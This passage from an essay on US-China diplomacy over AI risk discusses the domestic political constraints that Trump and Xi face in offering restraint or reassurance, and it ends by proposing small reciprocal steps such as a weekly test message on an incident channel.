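American and Chinese leaders have to explain any restraint to people who suspect that the other side invented the danger. In September 2026 Trump called fears about AI's threat to humanity a "sick conspiracy" meant to give China an advantage. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei fearmongering meant to give the United States an advantage. ChinaTechNews reports both reactions and says that both sides had softened their tone by the end of the summit.

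Anyone who reassures China directly is an easy target for American critics. When Milley's calls became public, Trump described them as treasonous. An officer who saw a similar misunderstanding developing today would have to weigh the risk of war against the risk to their career. That is a strong reason to give the new channel written authority from the president. Congress also discourages such reassurance, because members can attack a concession on chips long before it brings any benefit. Some Americans would like to bypass Washington. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the federal government might move slowly and that California could try cooperation first. A state can share testing methods, but it cannot promise anything about weapons or export controls.

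Xi also faces domestic constraints, though not a hostile legislature. Security officials and domestic chipmakers gain from distrust of America, and decades of official teaching about hegemony have prepared the public to see compromise as weakness. After the Belgrade bombing, crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing, and Jiang would have found it awkward to have a friendly conversation with Clinton that week. Xi can limit what people hear about a concession, so he has more freedom than Trump to make a quiet one, but a quiet concession does little for an American president who needs something to show Congress.

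The phrase "respect, fairness and reciprocity" is vague, but it helps with this because each leader can present his own step as something given in return for the other's. Osgood's method makes that harder at the start, since one side has to act first without a guarantee that the other will reciprocate. The weekly test message on the incident channel may be the easiest place to begin, because voters in either country are unlikely to object to it.
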